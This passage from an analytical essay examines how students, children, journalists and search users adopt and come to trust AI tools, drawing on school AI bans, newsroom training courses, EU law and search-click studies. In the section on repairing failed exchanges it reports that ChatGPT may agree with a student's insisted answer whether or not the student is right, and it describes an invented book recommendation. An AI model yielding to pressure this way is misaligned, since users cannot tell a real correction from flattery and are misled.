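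Sebastian and Tanner (2024), in *The Domestication of ChatGPT by University Students*, found that the tool's design, social media campaigns, word of mouth among students and fear of missing out all encouraged students to adopt it. Irish parents had bought home computers because they feared that their children would fall behind, and these students seem to have had the same fear for themselves. A friend who recommends ChatGPT before an exam can say that it is quick and useful but probably doesn't know how often it is wrong, and a student who is afraid of being the only one without it has little reason to ask.

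Once they had ChatGPT, the students in Sebastian and Tanner's study relied on themselves, using it as a "buddy" for ideas, study and feedback. Newcomers to the home internet, by contrast, had often learned beside a relative who was also looking at the screen.

### What 36 students typed

Most researchers studying students and AI ask students what they do, but for *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) read students' conversations. They recruited 36 undergraduates at one American university through campus flyers and paid them a small sum for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats. The chats ran from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to January 2024. A typical session took about 13 minutes. Use fell during spring break, summer and the winter holidays, so ChatGPT had evidently become a routine part of term-time work.

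Two researchers sorted 1,882 of the messages by hand and had an OpenAI model label the whole collection. Its labels agreed well with human judgement on samples. The researchers then grouped the uses they saw into five "use genres", Bakardjieva's term for patterns of use that people work out for themselves to suit their situation. They also counted phrases typical of each genre.

| Kind of use | What students did | Messages containing typical phrases |
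|---|---|---|
| Workhorse | Asked for facts, explanations or finished text | "Group of answer choices" 1,391; "what is" 643; "explain" 292 |
| Anthropomorphic sensemaking | Treated ChatGPT as someone to talk to | "please" 154; "thank you" or "thanks" 31 |
| Algorithmic auditing and repair | Pointed out faults and tried for a better answer | "wrong" 80; "rewrite" 56; "fix it" and similar 40 |
| Metacognitive processing | Put forward their own understanding to have it checked | "isn't it?" 15; "is this right" and similar 10 |
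| Trust calibration | Asked whether an answer deserved to be believed | "are you sure" 6; "how confident" 1 |

The workhorse was by far the most common, and its exchanges usually ended after one or two turns. About 13% of all the messages contain "Group of answer choices", which students pasted in along with multiple-choice questions. Counting phrases is a crude method, because a student can express doubt without typing "are you sure", and some of the 80 messages containing "wrong" may come from quoted quiz text. But better counting is unlikely to change the order much.

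The friendly messages were mostly ordinary politeness. Sebastian and Tanner report that ChatGPT helped students' mental health, but only a handful of messages in the Rutgers University team's collection mention personal difficulty, and nearly all of those had a practical purpose. One student wanted help with an email explaining a bad term. Both findings could be true, since getting the email written may be a relief.

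### Repairing a failed exchange

When ChatGPT gave a bad answer, students usually narrowed their question by pasting in the exact error message or adding a condition such as "if it helps v(0) = 0". They seldom started again with a broader question. Some corrected ChatGPT the way a programmer corrects code ("no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code"). Others told it that it was wrong and asked again in more detail. A few insisted on a particular answer ("i said its A, so say that").

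In one ten-turn exchange, a student deriving an equation for a tank in a chemical plant followed ChatGPT's working line by line, noticed a missing term ("you forgot to include the density") and supplied the correct equation. ChatGPT had not forgotten anything in the way a person does. Ammari and colleagues call explanations like the student's folk theories, and think students could act on them usefully even when they were inaccurate. A student who thinks ChatGPT has forgotten something will repeat it or open a new chat, and either may work. Students also tended to become more polite after a mistake, and one reassured ChatGPT that "there is no issue tho".

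Ammari and colleagues call the skill of diagnosing and recovering from such failures repair literacy. They argue that students acquire it through use and that it connects the skills that AI courses usually teach separately. They found that conversations in which something went wrong ran much longer than ordinary ones, and they take this as a sign that failure made students think harder. That may be true, at least for the student with the tank, but a long conversation can also mean that the student is stuck.

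Insisting on an answer is an unreliable way to correct ChatGPT, because it may give in whether or not the student is right. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that students cannot tell a real correction from mere agreement. ChatGPT's replies in the Rutgers collection contained "I apologize" 415 times, so an apology did little to show that the next answer would be better.

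Repair also begins only when a student notices a fault. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* found that students mostly mentioned false citations and invented facts. It suggests that these are probably just the errors people catch, since a reference that can't be found is easier to spot than a plausible mistake in an explanation. It cites a test in which medical trainees detected AI errors with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% when the clinical material was complex. Students are badly placed to notice mistakes in a subject they are still learning, which is where mistakes matter most to them.

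### "Are you sure its not piedmont"

Trust calibration, in which students adjusted how far they believed ChatGPT, was the rarest of the five kinds and appeared in the messages of only 7 of the 36 students. In a 62-turn session on geology, one student occasionally questioned an answer ("are you sure its not piedmont") before accepting it. Another asked whether ChatGPT had the correct pattern, "because i get a low accuracy". In a conversation about set theory, a student tested claims one at a time and corrected ChatGPT when it confused two similar symbols. Students often kept the structure of an answer and rejected its details, which is sensible because ChatGPT is better at writing than at recalling facts.

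One wrong answer rarely made the students doubt ChatGPT in general. None of them asked it which version it was, whether it could search the web, or what it did with their messages. By contrast, some smart speaker owners had wondered what data Amazon kept.

When a student asked for recent young adult fiction, ChatGPT recommended "Floodlight" by Anna Godbersen, with a detailed synopsis and a publication date of January 2022. The book did not exist, and ChatGPT had said elsewhere that its knowledge ended in September 2021. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues found that students also left without complaint after other answers that ChatGPT could not back up. They interpret this as unspoken distrust, but this student may equally have gone to a library to ask for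 the book.

The paper's opening summary describes students as continuously calibrating their trust and verifying ChatGPT's answers, but its later discussion says they more often accepted fluent answers without verifying them, especially when ChatGPT was warm and encouraging. The paper's counts support the later passage much better. Ammari and colleagues suggest that designers add back some friction, for instance by marking which claims are well supported or asking students to predict an answer before they see it. They did not test either idea. An experiment cited in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, though the effects on learning were mixed.

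### What chat logs leave out

When a student checks an answer against the textbook and finds it correct, the chat usually contains no record of the check. Seven out of 36 is therefore a minimum for the number of students who had doubts. Ammari and colleagues write that students compared answers with their lecture notes, but most such checking would happen outside the chat, so the logs can't show how common it was.

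The researchers also did not score ChatGPT's answers, and without knowing which ones were wrong, nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate like the 40% in the earlier example. If ChatGPT answered nearly all the pasted quiz questions correctly, students who accepted its answers without comment were relying on it appropriately, at least for getting the right answer. The logs also don't show whether students learned anything, or whether they handed the text in, rewrote it or threw it away.

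The 36 participants volunteered to share a year of private conversations with researchers, and they could have deleted some beforehand. The team collected no information on their fields of study or backgrounds, and could not see how they used Google or other chatbots. The chats date from ChatGPT's first year or so. Chatbots have since become much more accurate, so students who learned to distrust a book recommendation in 2023 may now be too cautious, while those who learned to accept everything are, by luck, misled less often.

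### Help or cheating

Television was fairly simple to judge morally, and a family that refused a satellite dish knew what the neighbours would think. With chatbots, the same message can be respectable or dishonest. A student who pastes in a multiple-choice question is revising if it comes from a practice quiz and cheating if it comes from a graded one, and no one can tell which from the logs.

The words people choose for chatbots show which uses they would like to count as acceptable. "Study buddy" and "feedback buddy" liken the chatbot's help to the help students have always given one another. In the Rutgers messages, students who asked ChatGPT to check their logic gates, or whether their reading of *Frankenstein* was right, had done the work first and could easily defend asking. Asking for a paragraph to hand in is harder to defend, and requests for finished material were the second-largest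 category in the collection. Many requests fall in between. One student wrote "just before I send the assignment task" and then asked how to run a statistical test. A teacher might call that a last-minute question or a shortcut, depending on what the assignment was meant to teach.

Sebastian and Tanner found that students recognised the ethical questions at the stage of conversion, when private use meets other people's opinions. Students can discuss their use openly only if they know roughly what those opinions are. If one teacher welcomes ChatGPT, another forbids it and a third has said nothing, it is safest to keep quiet with all three. Silence protects students from accusations, but it also keeps teachers and classmates from hearing about errors such as the novel that doesn't exist. Habits of checking a chatbot's answers could spread, as phone manners did, only if students were willing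 to show how they use it.

A clear ban removes the uncertainty but may not end the silence, since students who keep using a chatbot then have a definite reason to hide it. Clearly allowing use under set conditions seems more likely to bring it into the open. Los Angeles had such a rule until September 2026. Students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools once they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and read the district's policy on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. None of the studies here measured whether students under such a rule talk more freely, so the idea that it encourages openness is a guess.

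### New York and Los Angeles change course

The first school bans on ChatGPT were short. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022 and New York City in January 2023, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2026 New York proposed AI guidelines that sorted uses by traffic-light colours and marked almost everything students might do yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents objected strongly, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark".

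On 2 September 2026 both districts announced much stricter rules for the 2026–27 school year. New York's apply to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content on request. Schools may not use software that gives students access to it from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when students are about 13. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses, and at most 50,000 of them may join supervised trials of five AI tools. There are exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and those on career courses.

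Los Angeles restricted more age groups, blocking generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, but it was less specific about alternatives. The announcement surprised some of the district's officials.

New York's reasons were mostly about how children learn. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need teachers and human contact, and should "wrestle with tough problems on their own". At the press conference, he compared AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove but a sixteen-year-old is ready to learn (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, written for families, adds that these systems can be inaccurate or biased and make it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. This framing is also moral, but it treats AI more as a danger to the young than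 as a way for them to cheat. Los Angeles said it was restricting access while it reviewed how schools use AI and what safeguards they need.

Both policies also grew out of parents' worries about technology in schools, as Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. A coalition of New York teachers, parents and students had campaigned for a complete moratorium, and the campaign group Fairplay, in *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), wants a five-year ban in all American schools. Mills Rodrigo expects any attempt to relax the rules as quickly as in 2023 to meet organised opposition. If so, these groups have both changed the policies and made them harder to reverse.

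One advantage of the bans over the V-chip is that families don't have to do anything. New York is switching off the AI features in 38 programs its schools already use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), although officials had not named the programs when they announced the policy. Finding every such feature will be hard because software companies keep adding them.

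The districts can't do the same at home. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, a newsletter for educators, that students can still use ChatGPT and its rivals on their own devices and accounts. The Rutgers students' chats all came from personal accounts, and a block on university laptops would have done little to stop them. It is unknown how much students in the two districts do this. New York officials admitted before the ban that they had little hard data on their schools' AI use, so they will struggle to say what changed. Phone bans are the nearest comparison, and the English pupils who used their phones less at school did not seem to use them less overall.

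A ban could therefore leave children to form their habits of trust entirely at home, where, as with the early internet, some have a parent who can show them how to check an answer and others have nobody. This is the strongest argument against a ban. In its favour, a child who never gets used to asking a chatbot in class may ask chatbots fewer questions later, and an eight-year-old can hardly judge an answer about a subject she has just started. New York at least pairs its ban with lessons for older students, but these total only 90 minutes, compared with 300 minutes for the lateral reading lessons that improved American students' judgement of websites.

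Under the city's policy, teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work or make decisions about students, and they remain responsible for the accuracy of whatever they produce. A coalition of teachers, parents, students and experts will recommend what to do next in April 2027, before the school year under the ban ends.

### Children who build their own chatbots

Another way to teach children about AI errors is to let them make a chatbot and watch it fail. Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops for 115 learners. The 76 youngest, aged about seven to nine, attended a summer school for an hour a day over 13 days. The 24 middle school students, aged 10 to 13, came to a two-day camp, and 15 high school students took an online course. Each child chose a chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set sliders for traits such as how confident it should sound. They then tested it, let classmates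 try it, and revised it.

The two older groups rated themselves before and after on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Judging by the averages, 0 meant "not sure" and 2 meant "strongly agree".

| Self-rating | Ages 10–13, before and after | Ages 14–18, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of AI | 0.75, 1.39 | 0.93, 1.55 |
| Awareness of chatbot errors | 0.81, 1.35 | 1.04, 1.65 |
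| Confidence in building a chatbot people can trust | 0.10, 1.06 | 0.49, 1.49 |

All of these gains were unlikely to be due to chance, but the children were rating their own abilities. One statement was "I know what a 'hallucination' is in an AI chatbot", and anyone who has just had a lesson on the word is likely to agree with that. Another was about identifying a made-up answer, but the researchers did not report testing the children on a set of true and false answers. There was also no comparison group. The study shows that children came away feeling more able to detect errors, which would be a bad result if they had not become any better at it.

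The software planted errors on purpose. When a child's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent, the software could rewrite the reply to be fluent but wrong, with no sign of the change on the screen. The false answers stopped once the instructions improved. This guaranteed that children would encounter mistakes, but it may also have taught them, wrongly, that clear instructions stop an ordinary chatbot from making things up. One middle school student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and said afterwards "that helped a lot". The rule may have made the chatbot more accurate, or it may only have made the instructions specific enough to switch off the planted errors.

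The lesson for the youngest children seems better designed in this respect, because it sends them to a source outside the chatbot, as lateral reading does with websites. The children turned a toy into a talking character, and teachers could slip factual errors into its replies, according to *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), which describes the software. The children then compared the replies with what they had been reading. They did not fill in the survey, so the evidence on them comes mainly from their teachers and the software's records. One child said that a character from a class story was untrustworthy because he had eaten a whole picnic.

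The chatbots the older children built are more informative than the children's ratings of themselves. Of 34 chatbots that middle school students made for hobbies and fun, ten gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student, who had built a chatbot that gave false answers and another about science, called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This fits Lee and See's definition of trust, which is about whether an agent will help someone reach a goal, because the student meant the first chatbot as a joke. A classmate who asked that chatbot for help with homework would have a different goal and no way of knowing about the joke.

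Younger children also set their chatbots to sound more confident than high school students did, while the high school students more often had theirs explain their limits. Ozturk and colleagues treat this only as a hint about the effect of age, because the two groups took different courses in different settings. They also found that children still built confident chatbots just after learning that a confident chatbot can be wrong.

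### Who sets the routine

Schools can also bring AI into lessons as a tutor, either by granting access to it or by setting a routine for using it. Los Angeles's earlier rule granted access. The district described only conditions that students met before starting. After that, teachers or students presumably decided when to open a chatbot and what to ask it.

New York's high school trials also set a routine for how students use AI tools. Students may use Edia, a maths tool, for 20 minutes a week in class but not for homework, and Quill, a writing tool, for 15 minutes a week. The city says Edia coaches students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning. With Brisk Teaching, the teacher chooses the text or video that students practise on. New York City Public Schools expects such tools to help teachers work with one small group while the other students get support that a worksheet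 can't give.

The Rutgers students show why the difference could matter. They could open ChatGPT at any hour and had to decide for themselves whether to use it before or after trying a problem. Workhorse use was by far the most common, and a student who asks for the answer first gets less practice. A weekly session with a teacher in the room takes that decision away from the student. It intervenes at routinisation, a stage that a school does not guide if it only hands out accounts.

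That is an argument for setting the routine, but it is not evidence that the routine works. The Rutgers logs contain no grades, and the undergraduates were using a general chatbot, while New York chose tools made for teaching. High school students can also follow the classroom routine and still ask another chatbot for answers at home. A good routine for practising maths also may not teach students when to believe a chatbot. Of the five tools, Playlab comes closest to teaching this, since students use it partly to examine AI answers for bias and faulty reasoning, but the city allows at most two Playlab assignments per marking period.

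To test whether the routine makes a difference, researchers would have to give similar classes the same tutor and randomly choose which teachers run the sessions and which only hand out the login. They would then have to compare students' marks and how often students accepted a wrong answer. New York's trials come close to the teacher-led half of that design, but the city has promised only a limited evaluation. Schools also apply to take part, so the keenest ones will probably be over-represented. Unless the city randomly picks some applicants to wait a year, it will have no fair comparison for judging what students in the trials learn.

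## Newsrooms: a training course that shaped how journalists use AI

Schools choose their students' AI lessons, but journalists often sign up for training themselves, some of them before ChatGPT existed. Two researchers attended one of these courses and, more than two years later, asked participants what had come of it.

The JournalismAI Academy for Small Newsrooms is a free online course that a journalism think tank at the London School of Economics has run since 2021 with support from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for the news industry. Its manager, Tshepo Tshabalala, told The Media Online (2024) that large newsrooms had the money and technical skills to adopt AI while smaller ones did not, and that the project was trying to close that gap. By the end of 2025 the Academy had trained over 240 people, according to JournalismAI.

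In *Taming AI*, Schjøtt and Schaetz (2026) studied the two groups of 20 journalists who took the course in autumn 2022, one in the Americas and one in Asia and the Pacific. Each researcher followed one group for eight weeks, with two 90-minute sessions a week, taking notes and joining the discussions. The first week was introductory, the next six modules covered subjects such as key concepts, data and risks, and in the last week participants presented plans for their own newsrooms. Right after the course, the researchers interviewed 15 participants, three instructors and the two programme managers. They interviewed eight of those participants again in spring 2025. The researchers treated the course as part of commodification because it told journalists what AI was for and what they could realistically do with it.

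### From "monster" to tool

Schjøtt and Schaetz found four overlapping dimensions in the teaching and call the first demystifying. An instructor warned the Asia-Pacific group that AI might seem less cool once they understood it, then defined it and went through its main techniques. Another compared an AI system to a car, with AI as the engine and data as the fuel. An instructor in the Americas said that most uses needed no coding, which relieved people who had feared otherwise. One participant said the course had helped to "deconstruct the monster". The simplifications made AI approachable by leaving out most of how it works, although a later module covered its risks.

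Cultivating meant finding a worthwhile use for AI. "AI is not a hammer," one instructor said, and several told participants to start from a journalistic problem instead of the technology. This is sensible advice, and a newsroom that followed it could conclude that AI would solve none of its problems. But the same instructor promised participants that once they had worked out the problem, "AI will always work for you". Instructors described their own ambitious projects, such as using AI to look through thousands of pictures of the Amazon forest, but advised participants to pick simple, repetitive tasks. Afterwards, many participants planned to automate chores such as transcription, though a few hoped to use AI in investigations.

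Schjøtt and Schaetz group the lessons on cost and control under "managing". Instructors explained that building an AI system takes people to clean the data, build the model and maintain it. They advised small newsrooms to leave this to a vendor or, if money was short, to use cheap or free ready-made tools. Even ready-made tools could be expensive, because vendors price most AI products in US dollars. These tools also give a newsroom less control, and so less chance of catching errors. Some participants were uneasy about depending on Google and other large technology companies. Instructors shared the concern and described avoiding Google's tools in sensitive investigations, but the course rarely discussed what a small newsroom could do about this dependence.

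The last dimension, appropriating, was about taking AI back to work. Each participant filled in a "Playbook for AI Adoption", a template for planning how to bring AI into their organisation. Such a plan leaves little room for concluding that the newsroom should do without AI. One instructor urged participants to be "flagbearers to the cause" among their colleagues. Many left with a project to propose, and others looked forward to teaching their coworkers.

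### What they were doing in 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly after the course ended, so participants soon had tools that the lessons had not covered. By spring 2025 all eight were using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar products to try out ideas, summarise reports in search of stories, transcribe interviews and correct grammar. Few had gone beyond ready-made tools. One had won a grant to build a tool in-house, and two with technical backgrounds had experimented with training models or building on open-source software. As with the computer courses for disadvantaged women, what people could do afterwards depended a good deal on the resources they went back to.

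The course had also taught them some rules for using AI. Three said they guarded against false answers, for instance by always double-checking sources. One participant had learned from an instructor to ask himself how he would defend his use of AI, so that it would seem rational and not "a sort of lazy choice". He was anticipating other people's judgement, as the families who refused satellite dishes had done. Journalists have more reason than most people to adopt such a norm, since their mistakes appear in public under their own names. But these are the participants' own accounts, given to researchers who had attended the course with them. Nobody observed whether they checked answers or counted how many wrong ones they accepted.

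### Did the course make AI seem inevitable?

Schjøtt and Schaetz conclude that the Academy gave participants confidence and a useful framework, but also presented AI as something journalism had to adopt to make progress, even if that had drawbacks. Dependence on large technology companies came across as a condition of using AI rather than a reason to refuse it or demand something better. Pometti (2021), one of the instructors, had written after the first edition that newsrooms needed an AI strategy "now more than ever".

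The evidence for what the course taught is strong, because the researchers watched the lessons and had recordings of them. The evidence for its effect is much weaker, because there was no comparison group and people who enrol in an AI course are already interested in AI. Seven of the 15 did not take part in the second interviews, some because they had changed jobs, and anyone who had given up on AI may have been less inclined to talk about it.

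Schjøtt and Schaetz acknowledge that ChatGPT would also have changed participants' habits without the course. They had seen its influence in another study, *AI Hype and its Function*, for which they spent eight months following an Associated Press project on AI in local news. The agency's AI webinars had drawn fewer than 100 people each. Almost overnight after ChatGPT's release, they drew more than 1,500, according to The Journalist's Resource.

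The European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026) allows a rough comparison with journalists who mostly never attended the Academy. Their most common uses of AI were transcribing and summarising interviews (76%) and translating or subtitling (76%). The Academy's graduates were using AI for much the same tasks, so it is hard to argue that the course steered them towards those uses. The sense of inevitability also doesn't come only from courses. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, a director of the journalists' union in the Philippines calls AI an existential threat but expects AI writing to spread anyway, because newsrooms are under economic pressure.

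The course may have narrowed the choices of the participants' colleagues, if it narrowed anyone's. The participants had largely decided to use AI by the time they applied, but they returned as trained enthusiasts with a plan for colleagues who had not made that decision. Schjøtt and Schaetz did not interview those colleagues.

In 2026 JournalismAI renamed the programme the Strategy Lab, explaining that the question had shifted from whether to use AI to how to use it well. JournalismAI's *Most newsrooms don’t have an AI problem. They have a coordination problem* supports this, reporting that most applicants from Central and Eastern Europe had already started using AI on their own, usually in newsrooms with no agreed guidelines. Training now reaches many journalists after they have formed routines, when they probably need shared rules more than encouragement. Asking how to use AI well still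 assumes that a newsroom should use it, which newsrooms that have not adopted AI may want to discuss.

### Who pays for the lessons and who writes them

Teaching at the stage of commodification helps set the norm before people have much experience of their own, so it matters who funds and delivers it. Schjøtt and Schaetz cite an earlier study of machine-learning courses by IBM and Google, which found that the courses directed learners to the companies' own platforms. They report no such direct steering at the Academy, where some instructors openly avoided Google's products, and they leave the funders' motives to later research. They did find a bias that came from the instructors' experience. Most instructors worked for large, well-known organisations such as the Associated Press and *The Guardian*, and had seldom had to choose between a free tool and no tool. The evidence that the choice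 of instructors shaped the lessons is therefore stronger than the evidence that Google's money did.

OpenAI fills all the roles itself. In December 2025 it launched a training site for news organisations with two American groups that support local journalism, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. OpenAI (2025) says the site includes advice on writing newsroom policies and acknowledges journalists' concerns about trust, accuracy and jobs. But the introductory course, *AI Essentials for Journalists*, is about using ChatGPT. A reporter may well learn from it to check ChatGPT's answers, but it is less likely to teach her when a competitor's product or a phone call would be better.

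Such courses can fill a large gap in the training employers provide. In a Reuters Institute survey of British journalists, 32% said their main outlet provided AI training, while 57% said it used only tools made by other companies. Universities can also provide training, and for *No-panic pragmatism*, Jaakkola and Wiik (2025) surveyed Nordic journalism teachers on how ready they were to do so.

### A legal duty to teach

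European Union law requires many employers to teach their staff about AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others using AI on their behalf (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025). The rule applies regardless of size or sector, so it covers a newspaper whose reporters use a chatbot. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

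In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with an instruction to itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament rejected this and in March 2026 voted 569 to 45 for a package of amendments that kept a softer duty (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The final text came into force on 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the article explicitly states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act must recommend common objectives.

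This wording requires employers to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that organisations may choose the content and format of training, and need no certificate or outside trainer. It recommends that they record what the measures were, how long they lasted and who took part, and that they regularly evaluate whether the training met its aims. A publisher could presumably satisfy the article by putting its staff through OpenAI's free course and keeping a list of who took it. It would not have to check whether reporters accept fewer wrong answers afterwards, though it could easily do so by planting a few errors in a practice exercise.

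The duty also begins only once an organisation uses AI, so the law, like the Strategy Lab, addresses how to use AI rather than whether to use it. The German guidance goes further, saying that a high level of literacy lets organisations make full use of AI's "undisputed potential". Schjøtt and Schaetz heard much the same assumption in a Google-backed course, but the guidance comes from a public authority with no product to sell.

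The German regulator points employers to free courses from providers such as AI Campus and the appliedAI Institute for Europe, and to a network of about 100 instructors who help smaller firms. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* offers more than 40 examples from businesses and public bodies. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the survival of Article 4, though as a training provider it has an interest in the outcome.

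Journalists might get more independent teaching if someone else paid for it. In its 2026 opinion *Labour rights for journalists and media professionals as a safeguard for independence*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU, asked the Commission to fund projects that develop journalists' AI literacy and to consider helping to pay for "European Journalism Academies". The opinion passed by 209 votes to 4, but the Committee only advises.

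### Unions and the terms of use

Journalists' unions mostly accept AI for chores such as transcription, but they want to negotiate how it is used. The European Federation of Journalists sets out this view in *EFJ publishes its position on Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, which calls for employers and workers to agree on when reporters use AI, human review of AI-generated content, and equal access to training for local and freelance journalists. The federation's members also want to do some of the teaching and development themselves. In its 2026 study, 75% of responding unions wanted training programmes and 70.8% wanted money for union-led AI projects. Among individual journalists, 64.5% wanted training or workshops. The federation calls the survey large, but its percentages for journalists' concerns and interest in training are all consistent with a sample of just 31 people, so they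 may not represent the profession.

Unions have expressed their views on AI mainly through contracts, strikes and campaigns. Politico's contract required managers to warn the union and negotiate before introducing AI that would significantly change people's jobs. The union's leader told the Reuters Institute that the company had launched two AI projects without doing so, including one that wrote coverage of the Democratic National Convention. According to the European Federation of Journalists' *Resolutions and statements* (2026), Italian publishers rejected AI proposals from the journalists' union and refused to consult it on the subject, and more than 90% of Italian journalists joined a three-day strike over their contract, in which pay was also at issue. NewsGuild-CWA's *Standing up to protect journalism from AI slop* announced a campaign on behalf of 27,000 members in North America.

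A contract can stop a publisher from putting AI text under a reporter's name, which a training course cannot do. But it has much less influence on whether a reporter working alone on deadline believes a chatbot's summary of a court judgment. Nobody has measured whether journalists with such contracts rely on AI more appropriately than those without them.

Some newspapers have their own version of the Academy's flagbearers. At one paper owned by the American chain McClatchy, the newsroom's AI "champion" is also a union steward. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she was "a terrible champion" and had not found much in AI that was very useful. Unions at McClatchy have been negotiating over AI since mid-2025, but have not asked for a complete ban.

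## AI answers in search engines: reliance without a decision to adopt

People who read AI answers on a search page usually did not sign up for them, unlike the journalists who applied to the Academy and the Rutgers students who opened ChatGPT accounts. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, short answers that an AI system writes from web pages and that mostly appear above the ordinary results. Millions of people who only wanted a search engine began to get them without asking.

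AI answers in search reverse the usual order of domestication. Families argued about a television or a computer, brought it home and then built habits around it. By contrast, people had typed questions into the same search box for years, and had already settled how far to believe the results, when Google added AI answers. Google began this re-domestication, as Amazon did when it withdrew its recording setting.

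Some people who think they have refused AI probably read AI answers in search results every week. YouGov's 2026 study of online searching in Great Britain, reported in Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, found that 59% of those who did not use AI assistants had no plans to start, yet 85% of all online searchers had used a search engine in the previous 30 days. The older people who told Haddon that a new device was not for them could see the device, but people using a search engine may not notice the AI.

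### What people do when a summary appears

The best-known behavioural study is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, then reran their 68,879 Google searches in April to see which produced an AI summary. About 18% of the searches did, and 58% of the participants made at least one such search. Summaries were most common when people seemed to want an answer rather than a particular website. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words.

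| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the remaining visits led to another Google page or to a site not among the results. Even without a summary, people seldom clicked a result, and the summary roughly halved how often they did.

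The comparison is weakened because the two kinds of page answered different questions. Someone who types "how tall is the Eiffel Tower" might stop after one glance anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data with a statistical model that accounted for the wording of each search and each person's habits. The differences remained, though people's reasons for searching could still explain part of them.

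*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) removed most of that doubt with an experiment. The researchers paid 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

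Google generated a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary clicked through to outside websites 38 times per 100 searches, compared with 61 for people whose summaries were hidden. Seeing the summary also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% fall in clicks.

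Only summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared, affected clicking. Google chooses the position, so searches with a lower summary may be of a different kind, but it is plausible that people simply read the first thing they see.

More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure whether it had changed. Those who lost the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them. People had evidently been stopping at the summary without being attached to it, and had formed a habit of reliance that they could not have described to an interviewer.

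In a third group of 295 participants, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Many of them uninstalled the extension or used another one to get plain web results, which shows that people can resist a change they notice. Far more people left this group than the other two, so its results are only suggestive, but those who stayed clicked through to websites even less.

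In a newer analysis of search as a whole, the research firm SparkToro found that as much as 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to an outside site in the first four months of 2026, UCLA Anderson Review reports. Summaries can account for only part of that, since most searches in Pew's data ended without a click even when there was no summary.

### How often the answers are wrong

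Stopping at the summary is sensible if the summary is right. If summaries are right 95 times in 100, someone who opened the sources every time would do a lot of reading to catch five mistakes, most of which might be minor, such as an actor's age. It would be better to check only the answers that matter, such as the one about the child's rash. Neither Pew's records nor the experiment shows whether people do that, because the researchers counted clicks but did not score the summaries.

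The largest test of AI answers about news covered chat assistants, which are closely related to AI search summaries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised it with the BBC. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

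The 45% includes faults that affect readers in different ways. The journalists found major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of answers, and a reader who trusted those answers would be misled. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. An answer with these problems may still be true, but it gives readers no reliable link for checking it.

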